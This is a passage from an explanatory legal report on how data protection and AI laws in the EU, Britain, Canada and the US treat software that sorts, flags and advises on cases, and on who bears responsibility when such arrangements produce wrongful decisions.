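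A company cannot refuse an explanation just by invoking trade secrets. A court or data protection authority has to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to information. This would have helped OQ, since SCHUFA had refused to tell her the factors in her score.

An agency may also want secrecy because people could use an explanation to evade its checks. The tribunal in the British sham marriage case accepted that argument, but it was deciding a charity's freedom of information request, not a couple's request about their own rating. And a couple would need less information than the charity did, because they would have to understand only their own result, not every criterion and its weight.

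A person first has to show that the right applies. National courts disagree on whether organisations owe this information only for Article 22 decisions or more widely. The GDPR requires it "at least in those cases", which could support either view. Under the narrower view, an applicant may have to prove, without knowing how a flag worked, that it determined an official's decision.

### New British rules and a European proposal

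Britain kept the GDPR after Brexit but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, so British legislation includes the standard that EU regulators developed in guidelines. Organisations assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Article 22B allows significant automated decisions that use sensitive data only with explicit consent, or with a contract or legal authority together with a substantial public interest. Under Article 22C, people must receive information about any significant automated decision and be able to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22D lets the government refine these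 rules by regulation, including what counts as meaningful involvement.

The main change is that Britain now generally allows an organisation to make a significant decision by software alone, provided it has the safeguards in place and an ordinary legal basis for using the data. The EU prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies. Britain keeps tighter restrictions for sensitive data, so a benefits agency that uses only income and address data has more freedom there than one that also uses medical records.

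The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) explains the new rules in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). It issued this guidance for consultation on 31 March, and the text was still a draft in June. The ICO plans to withdraw the previous version once the new one is final, and to use the new guidance in preparing a statutory code of practice.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would state when organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that a solely automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The European Parliament and the Council would have to agree to the change. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* lists the existing Article 22 as still in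 force in the EU. The proposal would make it easier to rely on the contract exception, but would not specify whether a queue or a flag is a decision.

### Is hospital triage a decision?

In an example from the draft British guidance, the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), a hospital's software uses incoming patients' symptoms, medical history and demographic data to sort them into urgency categories. The ICO counts this as automated decision-making if the hospital uses the categories to triage patients without meaningful human involvement.

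Palmiotto reaches the opposite conclusion about case assignment under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR. In her view, the article does not apply because people are meaningfully involved. The software only assigns an application to a caseworker, who then decides it. She also excludes automated suspicion, because an official decides whether to investigate and makes the final decision.

Palmiotto and the ICO disagree mainly because they examine different decisions. Palmiotto looks at the decision on the visa or marriage, and at the official's choice to investigate. The ICO looks at the patient's urgency category. A doctor who sees the patient three hours later takes part in the treatment, but not in the decision to make the patient wait. The difference in law explains little of the disagreement, since the test under both sets of rules is whether a significant decision was made without meaningful human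 involvement.

The ICO's approach is more convincing when the wait itself can cause harm. If the doctor's later involvement were enough to take the triage outside the law, an urgent patient wrongly coded green, Palmiotto's own example, would lose the law's protection. The ICO advises organisations to consider the decision, its effect and the human role together, because if they misidentify the decision that matters, they may look for human involvement at the wrong point.

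This does not make every automatic queue a significant decision. The five extra days that complex visit visa applications took in Croydon will rarely affect a tourist seriously, though they might make someone miss a funeral. A disability claimant who waits months longer without an income has a much stronger case. The ICO does not say in its example how serious a delay must be, and a court would probably have to consider what the person was waiting for as well as how long they waited.

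Mike's position on EU law is close to the ICO's. Citing the health lawyer Hannah van Kolfschooten, he argues that Article 22 applies to medical triage software when clinicians lack the criteria or the practical opportunity to depart from its output. A hospital could meet that concern by having a nurse assess every patient and change the category where necessary. If the nurse saw only the patients the software had marked red, no human would be involved in triaging those it had wrongly marked green.

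The hospital would also face the stricter British rule, because symptoms and medical history are health data. An unconscious patient cannot give explicit consent, and an emergency patient in a public hospital usually has no contract with it. Without legal authority for fully automatic triage, the hospital would therefore need a nurse or doctor with real power to change the patient's category.

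## How AI laws classify allocation, flags and advice

The EU's AI Act classifies a system by its intended use. The provider, meaning the company or agency that develops the system, must work out whether that use is "high-risk" before the system affects anyone. High-risk systems are allowed, but their providers must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. By contrast, a court applying Article 22 of the GDPR looks at a decision about one person and asks whether a human took a real part in it.

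### From the list to the exemptions

The rules are in Article 6 of the Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page. For software that sorts cases or advises on them, they come down to four questions:

1. Is it an AI system? It must infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Software that only carries out rules written by people generally does not count.
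2. Does its intended purpose appear in Annex III? This annex lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration. The list is closed, so a harmful use that is missing from it is not high-risk under this route unless the Commission adds it.
3. Does one of the four exemptions in Article 6(3) apply?
4. Does the system profile people? If it does, the provider cannot use any of the exemptions.

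A separate route covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, apply these questions to dozens of examples, including those below. The guidelines are not binding, because only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

| Exemption | Task that qualifies | What would disqualify it |
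|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents into fixed folders | Marking some documents as less useful |
| Improving completed human work | Correcting the grammar of a finished decision | Adding reasons the official did not give |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Checking closed benefit files for inconsistencies | Proposing results in live cases |
| Preparatory task | Translating an asylum interview | Assessing whether the applicant is credible |

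Article 6(3) also requires that an exempt system not pose a significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The European Commission considers meeting one of the four exemptions enough for a system to be exempt, even if some risk remains, but says providers must read the exemptions narrowly and in light of this general condition.

These two instructions can conflict. Translating an interview is preparatory work, but one mistranslated date can make an asylum applicant look dishonest. The Commission seems to judge a system's influence by its intended contribution rather than by the possible effects of its mistakes.

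Profiling has the same meaning as in the GDPR, so it requires evaluating the person. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but predicting their behaviour from those facts is. The profiling rule only removes exemptions and doesn't add uses to Annex III, so a system whose purpose is not listed there can profile people without becoming high-risk.

### Benefits: who reads the file and who faces checks

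The European Commission's draft distinguishes assigning cases from flagging them for follow-up most clearly in its examples about public benefits. Software that only indicates which body or official should assess an application is outside the listed use because it does not evaluate the applicant's eligibility. Software that looks for irregularities or signs of fraud and flags applications for investigation is high-risk, even though a case handler then decides whether the claim is fraudulent. The Commission reasons that the flag determines who faces further scrutiny, delay, suspended payments or possible refusal.

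Prioritising applications is high-risk too. The Commission's examples include ranking people for social housing, distributing scarce hours of home care, and assessing and ordering income support claims when an agency can't process them all promptly. The last example would probably cover an EU agency's use of a model like the US Quick Disability Determinations model, because that model's predictions affect how long people wait.

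The Commission's line therefore runs through the middle of case assignment. Only the choice of who handles a case is clearly outside the list.

That choice is hard to isolate in a working office. Suppose software sends complex claims to four senior examiners and the rest to twenty junior ones. If the seniors have a six-week backlog and the juniors a one-week backlog, sending a claim to a senior examiner also makes the claimant wait five weeks longer. The Commission's examples of prioritisation all involve some judgement about eligibility or need, so a delay that is only a by-product of routing probably does not count as prioritisation.

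Another pair of examples is harder to reconcile. Software that indicates which body should assess an application further is outside the list. But software that assesses healthcare applications to determine whether an external body should examine them in depth is high-risk, even if a case handler decides to forward them. The difference seems to be that the first indicates who should examine an application, while the second determines whether it needs in-depth examination. A program that sends doubtful applications to a specialist body and all others to ordinary staff does both.

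### Visas: a stricter starting point

For migration, Annex III of the EU AI Act lists systems that assess the risk a person poses when entering a country, and systems that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. The European Commission counts sorting visa files as helping to examine applications, so the provider of a sorting system needs an exemption to avoid the high-risk classification.

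Software can qualify if it sorts or assigns files for administrative handling by "public and objective criteria". It must not assess the application's content, determine the procedural track or otherwise steer the examination.

This difference matters even when neither system is classified as high-risk. A provider who claims an exemption must document the reasons and register the system in an EU database, but a provider whose system is outside the list has neither duty. There should therefore be a public record of a program that assigns visa files, but there may be none for a program that assigns benefit claims in the same way. The visa program would also lose its exemption if it profiled people. That rule would not affect the benefits program, because it does not rely on an exemption.

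A system that flags a named traveller for further checks is high-risk, and no exemption is available, because it profiles the traveller and influences how officials treat them. The classification changes if the authorities treat a whole group alike. For example, if software finds that a route carries a high risk of infection and everyone on one flight has to take a test, the Commission considers this outside the listed use, provided that the software does not pick out individual passengers.

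Its examples about cars show that classification depends heavily on how a provider frames an output. Licence plate software can send vehicles with unusually long journeys to a lane for technical inspection without being high-risk, even if guards routinely check the passengers as well. If the software uses the same data to mark a named traveller as a migration risk, it is high-risk, though a family stopped at the border might not notice any difference.

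### Recommendations, facts and summaries

General information for the person deciding, such as a reference to the relevant law, can count as preparatory. In the Commission's view, a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case cannot be preparatory because it plays a decisive role.

That is not always true in practice. Allegheny workers, for example, rejected a third of their mandatory labels. But a provider can apply the rule before anyone knows how much caseworkers will rely on the system, which is an advantage over the "determining role" test in SCHUFA.

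The draft illustrates the rule with two chatbots. The first gives a case handler facts from a healthcare application, such as the applicant's age, and is exempt. The second answers legal questions about whether a particular person qualifies for care benefits, and is high-risk even though the case handler remains responsible for the decision.

Dialect recognition counts as high-risk when officials use it to examine an asylum claim. The Commission's example covers speech analysis that helps an official decide what to investigate further, as well as what to treat as proven. The DIAS software would therefore probably stay on the high-risk list even if, as the German government maintains, its results only help officials choose interview questions.

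Neutral summaries of asylum interviews can be exempt. They lose the exemption if they assess credibility, add something the applicant did not say, or connect the applicant's statements to the legal rules. Summaries of medical reports in healthcare benefit cases can also be exempt if the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports.

This may be the weakest exemption, because a neutral summary can still omit a decisive fact, and the only safeguard is for the official to check the original.

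### Why adding a reviewer does not help

The Home Office defended its visa tool by saying that officials made the decisions. This defence would have little force under the AI Act, because classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which adding a reviewer does not change. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If that oversight made a system low-risk, a provider could avoid the other high-risk requirements just by adding a reviewer.

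In one of the Commission's examples, software monitors emergency calls waiting in a queue and alerts staff to those that sound life-threatening. This software is high-risk even though the call-taker decides which call to answer first. Software that prioritises patients in an emergency department is also high-risk, even if it makes no clinical assessment. Annex III names emergency triage, so the provider of the hospital's software does not have to work out which step counts as the decision, as it would have to under data protection law.

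The human role can still help show that a task is preparatory, as it does with medical summaries. But a provider cannot make fraud flagging a preparatory task by writing in the manual that an official must look at every flag.

An arrangement can therefore fall under the AI Act but not Article 22, or the reverse. If an official properly reviews each flag before an investigation, the decision to investigate may fall outside Article 22, but the system is still high-risk under the AI Act. The Finnish lender's age rule fell under Article 22 but is probably too simple to be an AI system.

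### Why linked components count as one system

A provider might also try to avoid the rules by dividing a system into parts. The European Commission gives an example with two components. The first uses AI to calculate overstay rates by route and season, without naming anyone. The second is an ordinary rules engine that applies those rates to named travellers and sends some of them for secondary screening.

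Neither component would be high-risk on its own, because the first doesn't assess individuals and the second isn't AI. Together they assess the risk a particular person poses, so the Commission treats them as one high-risk system. It applies the same principle to AI agents that coordinate their actions.

A component can keep its exemption if it is separable and its output does not shape the examination of a case. A stand-alone program that finds duplicate attachments would presumably qualify. If the same function were built into an assistant that also flags weaknesses in an applicant's story, the whole assistant would be high-risk.

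### Testing the rules on two visa tools

The AI Act never applied to the Home Office's visa streaming tool, because Britain had left the EU before the Act existed. But the tool closely resembles an example that the Commission's draft classes as high-risk, a system that ranks visa applicants by their predicted risk of overstaying, "using nationality and similar proxies", and sends specific groups to more intensive tracks. Had the Act applied, calling the tool a means of allocation would not have kept it out of the high-risk class, since it assessed risk, which is a listed use, and profiled applicants, which rules out an exemption.

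It is difficult to say whether the tool was AI at all, which is the first question. If officials wrote the yes/no questions in the 2017 version and fixed the result of each answer, that version was probably outside the Act. The later version, which added up scores, would be more likely to count as AI if software had learned the scores from past data than if an official had chosen them after reading a spreadsheet. An applicant rated red would have faced the same scrutiny in each case.

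The tool's successor, which labelled applications "complex" or "non-complex", is harder to classify, even assuming it was AI. Some of its original criteria, such as whether the visit would last less than a month, look objective. If the criteria were also public, that would favour an exemption. But the label also determined which queue an application joined and how much of an officer's time it got.

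The draft does not define "procedural track". The term could cover only procedures that the law treats separately, such as an accelerated asylum procedure, or any route on which officials examine applications more closely. The Commission's instruction to read exemptions narrowly favours the second meaning, which would make the routing tool high-risk.

The criterion that compared the cost of the trip with the applicant's income may also have involved profiling. If the aim was to judge whether the person could plausibly afford the visit, the tool was evaluating their economic situation and could not be exempt. But the comparison might have been a simple calculation used to estimate how long the file would take to read.

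The nationality profiles that the Home Office added later are easier to classify. The Commission lists a similar practice, applying group-level risk indicators to named travellers, as high-risk. Here too, the Act would not apply if no AI were involved, for example if staff calculated the rates of asylum claims themselves and wrote the profiles by hand.

### Does the Act overlook triage?

Palmiotto criticised Article 6 in 2024, before the Commission had drafted its examples. She objected that Annex III does not list automated case management, and that the exemptions seem based on the assumption that fundamental rights are safe whenever a system lacks a prevalent role in the decision. But she accepted that systems flagging people as security or migration risks were high-risk.

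The draft addresses part of her criticism by extending the high-risk class to benefit fraud flags and prioritisation. It also brings the sorting of visa files under a listed use, although an exemption may apply. Her objection still holds for benefit claims that software sends to the wrong official, because redirecting a claim does not recover the lost time.

Palmiotto also worried that providers would classify their own systems, and the draft confirms that they do. National market surveillance authorities can check the classification and fine a provider who misclassified a system to avoid the rules. They can look up exempt systems in the database, but they have no such list of systems whose providers decided that Annex III did not cover them. Most benefit allocation tools would be among these unlisted systems.

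### When the duties begin

The duties for systems in Annex III of the AI Act were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by that October.

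The deadline is later for many existing systems. The European Commission notes in its draft that public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. A benefits agency could therefore keep using a fraud model for several years before the requirements apply to it, unless the agency significantly changes the model's design.

The examples in the draft guidelines may also change before the duties begin. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the consultation closed on 23 July and the European Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. In September, the Commission's online checklist, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, still called the guidelines a draft.

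### Thresholds in North America

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued for federal departments, covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in an administrative decision, whether or not the technology is AI. It does not limit this to a fixed list of uses. Sorting, flagging and recommending can all count as assistance, so the directive could cover a hand-written scoring rule that is outside the AI Act's scope.

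A department then answers a questionnaire that places the system in one of four impact levels. The lowest is for slight, easily reversed effects, and the highest is for severe, permanent ones. The system may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

Safeguards can lower a system's classification, unlike in the EU. A system with a raw impact score of 55% would fall in the third level, which starts just above 50%. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, the questionnaire reduces the impact score by 15%, to about 47%. The system then drops to the second level, where a person doesn't have to make the final decision.

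In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget set a different threshold for federal agencies in its memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A system that meets this test is high-impact even if a human oversees it.

The US threshold for advice is higher than the EU's. If a disability examiner weighs a recommendation against 1,000 pages of medical records, the recommendation might not be a principal basis for the decision. Under the EU draft, a specific recommendation on a benefit claim is high-risk however much weight the examiner gives it. The US test applies to actions as well as decisions, which matters for flags. If an agency visits people mainly because software flagged them, the flag is a principal basis for the visit, though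 the agency may dispute whether a visit counts as a significant effect.

California adopted two sets of rules in 2025 that treat systems assisting human decisions in nearly opposite ways. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations for businesses cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, but the agency dropped this provision. By contrast, the state Civil Rights Council's rules against employment discrimination include systems that only facilitate a human decision.

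| Rules | Who must follow them | Threshold | Can a human reviewer take the system out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Public and private bodies | A listed purpose with no exemption | No |
| Canadian directive | Federal departments | Assists or replaces an official's judgement | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Principal basis for a significant decision or action | No |
| California privacy rules | Businesses covered by the state's privacy law | Replaces or substantially replaces a human decision | Yes, if the review is meaningful |
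| California employment rules | Employers | Makes or facilitates an employment decision | No |

An employer in California might let software rank 400 applicants and have a recruiter read only the top 50 applications. The state's privacy rules would probably cover the 350 rejections that nobody reviewed, but not the recruiter's choice among the other 50. If the recruiter read all 400 applications carefully with the scores alongside, the privacy rules would not apply. The state's employment rules would cover the software in both cases. If the employer were in the EU, the software's provider would also have to treat it as high-risk in both cases, because selecting job applicants is a listed use and ranking them is profiling.

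## Who answers for what

An agency can comply with every AI law and still refuse a claim by mistake. A caseworker can fairly be held responsible for such a mistake only if they could have noticed and prevented it, and that depends on how the software's output reached them.

### What each position allows

| | Receiving an assigned case | Acting on a flag | Deciding what the system left over | Deciding with advice |
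|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the caseworker can know | The file and perhaps its label, but rarely the reason for the label | That the system flagged the person, and sometimes why | That the software did not settle the case, but seldom why | The file and the output, but often not how the software produced it |
| What they can change | The decision, and sometimes the queue | Whether to investigate, and what to conclude | Only the cases they receive | The weight of the advice, and the decision |
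| Errors they never see | Hard cases that went to someone else | People the system failed to flag | Cases the software settled wrongly | Facts the advice left out, unless they read the sources |
| Who set the threshold | Managers who designed the routing | Managers, sometimes with the developer | Managers, within limits set by law | Developers or managers, if the advice has a cut-off |
| What the affected person can usually learn | That they are waiting | Often nothing until the checks begin | That a person has their case, if they ask | The reasons for the decision, but not always that software advised |
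| What they can usually challenge | The decision, but not the wait | The decision, but not the checks | The decision, but not the sorting | The decision, and the advice if they know about it |

Someone other than the caseworker sets the threshold in every column. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) distinguish a strategic decision-maker, who chooses the algorithm to pursue a wider goal such as lower unemployment, from a practical decision-maker, who reviews its recommendations about individuals. Hotline workers in Allegheny County had the practical role. They could reject a "mandatory" label but could not lower the cut-off from 18 to 16.

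Practical decision-makers have more power than the table may suggest. Tschiatschek and colleagues show that they can defeat the purpose of a system even if they are allowed to change only a small share of its recommendations. Suppose software at a job centre assesses 1,000 people and recommends 50 women and 50 men for training. Counsellors withdraw 25 of the women's places and give them to 25 more men. They have followed the software in 95% of cases, yet women's share of the places has fallen from a half to a quarter.

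Counsellors who did that would have to answer for it, no matter who chose the software. The same goes for the Dutch officials who chose which students to visit.

### One wrongful refusal

Suppose a housing benefit agency uses all four arrangements. A woman who qualifies for the benefit has moved three times in a year, and the agency refuses her claim after six steps:

1. Managers in the fraud team set the threshold for flags at 70. They chose that number because it produces about 500 flags a month, which is as many as the investigators can handle.
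2. The software approves claims that score below 20. Hers scores 74, mainly because of the moves, so it goes to staff with a flag.
3. An investigator asks for her tenancy agreement. The letter template takes her address from an old record, and the post office returns the letter.
4. A routing tool puts the claim in a queue for incomplete files, where officers have a target of 40 decisions a day.
5. A program summarises the file. The summary mentions that she sent no evidence but not that the letter came back.
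6. An officer reads the summary and refuses the claim.

The officer could have found the returned letter by opening the full file, although the target allows only about eleven minutes per case. The investigator could have telephoned the applicant. The developers could have made the program report returned post, and the managers could have made the template use the address on the application. Any one of these actions would probably have prevented the refusal, so asking whose action made the difference does not single out any of these people.

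It is more useful to ask who could have seen the problem coming. If 8% of the 500 letters sent each month go to the wrong address, each of the 40 officers sees about one such case a month, and it looks like a claimant who ignored a letter. Someone who counted the returned letters would notice that the model picks out people who move often, whose old records are the most likely to be wrong. Only the agency could see that pattern, although the officer had a chance to save this claimant.

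She would probably win an appeal once she produced her tenancy agreement. The tribunal would not need to ask about the letter template, and the next month's 40 letters would go astray too.

### Blaming the nearest person

The officer's name is on the refusal, so the officer is easy to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

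One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators, believing there was too much water, shut off pumps that would have helped, and early headlines blamed human error. But the operators had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generators, and the tank they used to infer it stayed full throughout. Managers had also let a clogged pipe cause trouble for weeks.

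Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled a stall they could have recovered from. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. Elish points out that, under its certification, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so any failure after that counts as the pilot's.

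An agency can reason in the same way. If its manual says that the software only advises and the officer decides, every wrong decision is the officer's by definition. Selective automation also resembles the handover in the cockpit, because the software handles the routine cases and leaves the difficult ones to a person. A new caseworker who never decides an ordinary claim has little chance to learn what one looks like.

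Elish also wrote about a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors later decided Uber was not criminally liable, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking away from the road, so the blame had some basis, but it fell on the driver alone.

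Operators do not always become crumple zones that absorb the blame for a system's failure. Elish gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Technicians had no way of knowing that it had malfunctioned. The accidents became public only after months of inquiries, and by then the fault had already been placed with the manufacturer. Her argument concerns public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

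Wrongful refusals also usually come to light slowly, which may explain why blame in the benefits and grants scandals has often moved up the hierarchy. A minister apologised for the Dutch student checks, and the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits affair. Elish's warning seems to apply better to single mistakes that never become part of a public pattern, where the only explanation given may be that the officer should have read the file.

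### Do oversight rules protect the tool?

Lawmakers often respond to doubts about software by requiring a person to oversee it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the required oversight. Green argued that the policies therefore make faulty and controversial tools look legitimate and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability while frontline staff take the blame.

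An agency might, for instance, answer a complaint that its fraud model is unreliable by saying that an official reviews every flag. The agency then avoids having to defend the model, and its critics have to show that the review doesn't work, usually without access to the records.

Green's first objection is too sweeping if it means that people never catch a system's errors, since the Allegheny workers often did. But many agencies that promise human review have not checked whether their staff have the advantages those workers had, such as access to the original records.

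Green proposes institutional oversight, which puts the burden of proof on the agency. The agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public must then be able to review that justification, and the agency may adopt the tool only after democratic approval.

The Home Office's trial of asylum interview summaries would probably not meet that requirement, because specialists removed the faulty summaries before officials saw them. Under Green's scheme, the department would have had to run a trial with some faulty summaries left in, using closed cases so that no applicant was harmed.

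Democratic approval is the weaker half of the proposal. The Dutch parliament passed the SyRI legislation that a court later found to violate the right to private life, and the criteria for the student checks were public for years before anyone objected to their effects. Approval also becomes outdated. An agency that lowers a threshold from 70 to 60 changes who gets investigated without adopting a new tool, so approval should cover the threshold as well as the model.

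### Saying what the human is for

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers add a person to an automated process without saying what that person is supposed to achieve, perhaps assuming that the combination will have the strengths of both. The paper lists nine roles a human might have, including correcting errors, stopping the system in an emergency, giving reasons, treating the affected person with dignity, slowing the process down and bearing liability.

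These roles need different working conditions. An officer whose job is to correct errors needs the original records and enough time to read them. An officer whose job is to treat a suspected couple with dignity needs to meet them and listen, and may do that well without making the result more accurate. An officer whose job is to slow an investigation down can't also have a target of 40 cases a day.

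The proposal would help most where an official acts on a flag, because agencies tend to call that job "review" without saying whether the official should look for innocent explanations as well as grounds for suspicion. A defined role also gives an auditor something to measure. This could be the share of wrong flags the official rejects, if the role is to correct errors, or whether people had a chance to explain themselves before the agency acted, if the role is to protect their dignity.

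But a job description doesn't give someone the time or authority to do the job. Narrow roles can also leave gaps between them. In the housing example, the investigator might be responsible for requesting documents and the officer for checking whether they had arrived. Even if both did their jobs, no one would be responsible for finding out why a letter came back.

### Making the organisation responsible

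Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, call such a gap a "responsibility vacuum". Managers buy a system, developers build it, others look after the data, and caseworkers use it, but nobody can say who is responsible for the result in a particular case. They propose that the organisation assign these responsibilities before it introduces the system. They also limit what the organisation may demand from staff: "Responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making." On this view, an employer may not hold caseworkers accountable for discriminatory recommendations if they have to use the system and cannot examine it.

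VerA, an online questionnaire built with the Vienna Chamber of Labour, is meant to find mismatches. An organisation names the people involved and states who performs each task, who has to solve problems and bear the consequences, who has the authority to change things, and how these people can complain to one another. The organisation can also answer "nobody".

If the housing agency answered honestly, the tool could show that the officer bears the consequences of wrong refusals but has no authority to correct the address record, and that nobody is responsible for returned letters. If the fraud managers also evaluate the model, the tool could show that the evaluation is not independent.

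The pandemic prevented Adensamer and colleagues from trying the tool in case studies, so there is no evidence yet that it prevents mistakes. The tool also relies on what the organisation reports about itself. An agency could name a manager as responsible for the threshold without giving that manager any figures on wrongly flagged people.

The most serious objection to organisational responsibility is that it may make individuals careless. Adensamer and colleagues themselves cite research in which people who felt accountable for their decisions examined them more thoroughly and were less prone to automation bias. An officer who knows that the agency will take all the blame has less reason to open the full file.

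The two kinds of responsibility can coexist if each person or body answers for what they control. The officer can answer for reading what they had time to read and for the reasons they gave. The managers can answer for the threshold, the target and the address records. The agency should also name a senior official who has to explain the whole arrangement, as the head of the DWP does to Parliament. Otherwise, a claimant may get an apology from the organisation but no explanation.

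### Fettering and delegation

Public law had rules about who must decide long before agencies used software. One of them forbids officials to fetter their discretion. British Oxygen, which had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each, challenged a British ministry's refusal to give investment grants for any item costing less than £25. The House of Lords ruled against the company in 1970, holding that an authority may have a policy as precise as a rule, provided it will listen to "anyone with something new to say".

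An agency can therefore adopt a scoring threshold as policy if somebody is able and willing to depart from it. An official who follows every recommendation without considering the applicant's arguments breaks the rule against fettering discretion, even if the recommendations are good. The visa streaming tool came close to breaking this rule, because in most cases officers needed a manager's approval to depart from its colour rating. ETIAS's mandatory refusals don't raise this problem, because the legislation leaves officials no discretion.

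The rule is harder to apply to queues and flags, because applicants seldom know about them in time to say anything new. A court might also treat the choice of queue as internal administration rather than a use of the power to grant or refuse.

The other rule, on delegation, is that a person given a power by legislation may not let someone else exercise it without authority. British ministers can't decide thousands of cases personally, so the Court of Appeal held in *Carltona* (1943) that officials may act in a minister's name. The court relied partly on the minister's accountability to Parliament for what the officials do.

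It is doubtful whether this reasoning extends to software. A minister can answer to Parliament for the officials who chose a model, but the model has not considered anyone's case on the minister's behalf. Public Law Project relied on a similar argument in its challenge to the sham marriage tool.

A person can also delegate a decision improperly while still signing it. In *Lavender* (1970), a company wanted to extract gravel from farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to grant it only if the agriculture minister did not object. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let his colleague decide. An official who refuses a claim whenever its fraud score is high makes the same mistake.

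Requiring human thought for a decision to count can also hurt the person affected. In *Pintarich* (2018), a computer-generated letter from the Australian Taxation Office appeared to release a taxpayer from much of the interest on a debt. The office later said that nobody had decided this. A majority of the Federal Court agreed that there had been no decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one, so the taxpayer could not rely on the letter.

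When a court finds fettering or improper delegation, it usually quashes only the challenged decision and sends it back to the agency. The agency may then reach the same result properly, and it can keep the threshold unless the court finds the policy itself unlawful. These rules bind public bodies, so they generally do not help a job applicant rejected by a company's software.

### When staff do not act on a flag

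A flag also creates a record that an organisation had some warning, so doing nothing can itself become a failure. The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, is a well-documented case, although it concerns a technology company and not a public agency. The attack on 10 February 2026 killed eight people and wounded 27 (Government of British Columbia, 2026).

Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated system had detected the attacker's ChatGPT account. Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, described what followed in a letter to Canada's AI minister dated 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). Staff reviewed the account to decide whether it broke the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. The attacker then used a second account, which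 OpenAI discovered only after the shooting.

Victims and their families give a different account in their lawsuits. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended alerting the police, but that the public relations team overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies that public relations played any part and says the executive named in the complaints was not involved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

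Responsibility depends on which version of events is right. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account today under its revised criteria. If OpenAI did not report it earlier because of the old criteria, the people who wrote those criteria are more responsible than the reviewer who applied them. If the investigators did recommend a report, the people who rejected that recommendation have to explain why. The reviewer would be mainly at fault only if the conversations had met the old threshold and the reviewer had missed this.

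Records of the review could show which of these happened, but outsiders have struggled to obtain evidence. British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province has sued OpenAI in California. Its claim that one telephone call to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*) is also still an allegation.

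Hindsight makes the flag look clearer than it may have been. Judging the threshold fairly would require knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI closed whose users never hurt anyone. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, adds that the police knew about the attacker's mental health crises and the guns in the home, while OpenAI had only the chats. A legal duty to report might flood the police with ambiguous cases, because companies would report anything doubtful to protect themselves.

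But the same facts support reporting, because only the police could combine the information. If companies sent the police 2,000 reports a year and a quick check found guns and a recent crisis in 1% of them, 20 cases would need urgent attention. The police would also have received the private conversations of 1,980 other people, which is a real harm even if each check takes five minutes.

European public authorities already have a related duty. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state can violate the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. A flag could help prove that an authority ought to have known of such a risk, but it would be weak evidence by itself if most flags were false.

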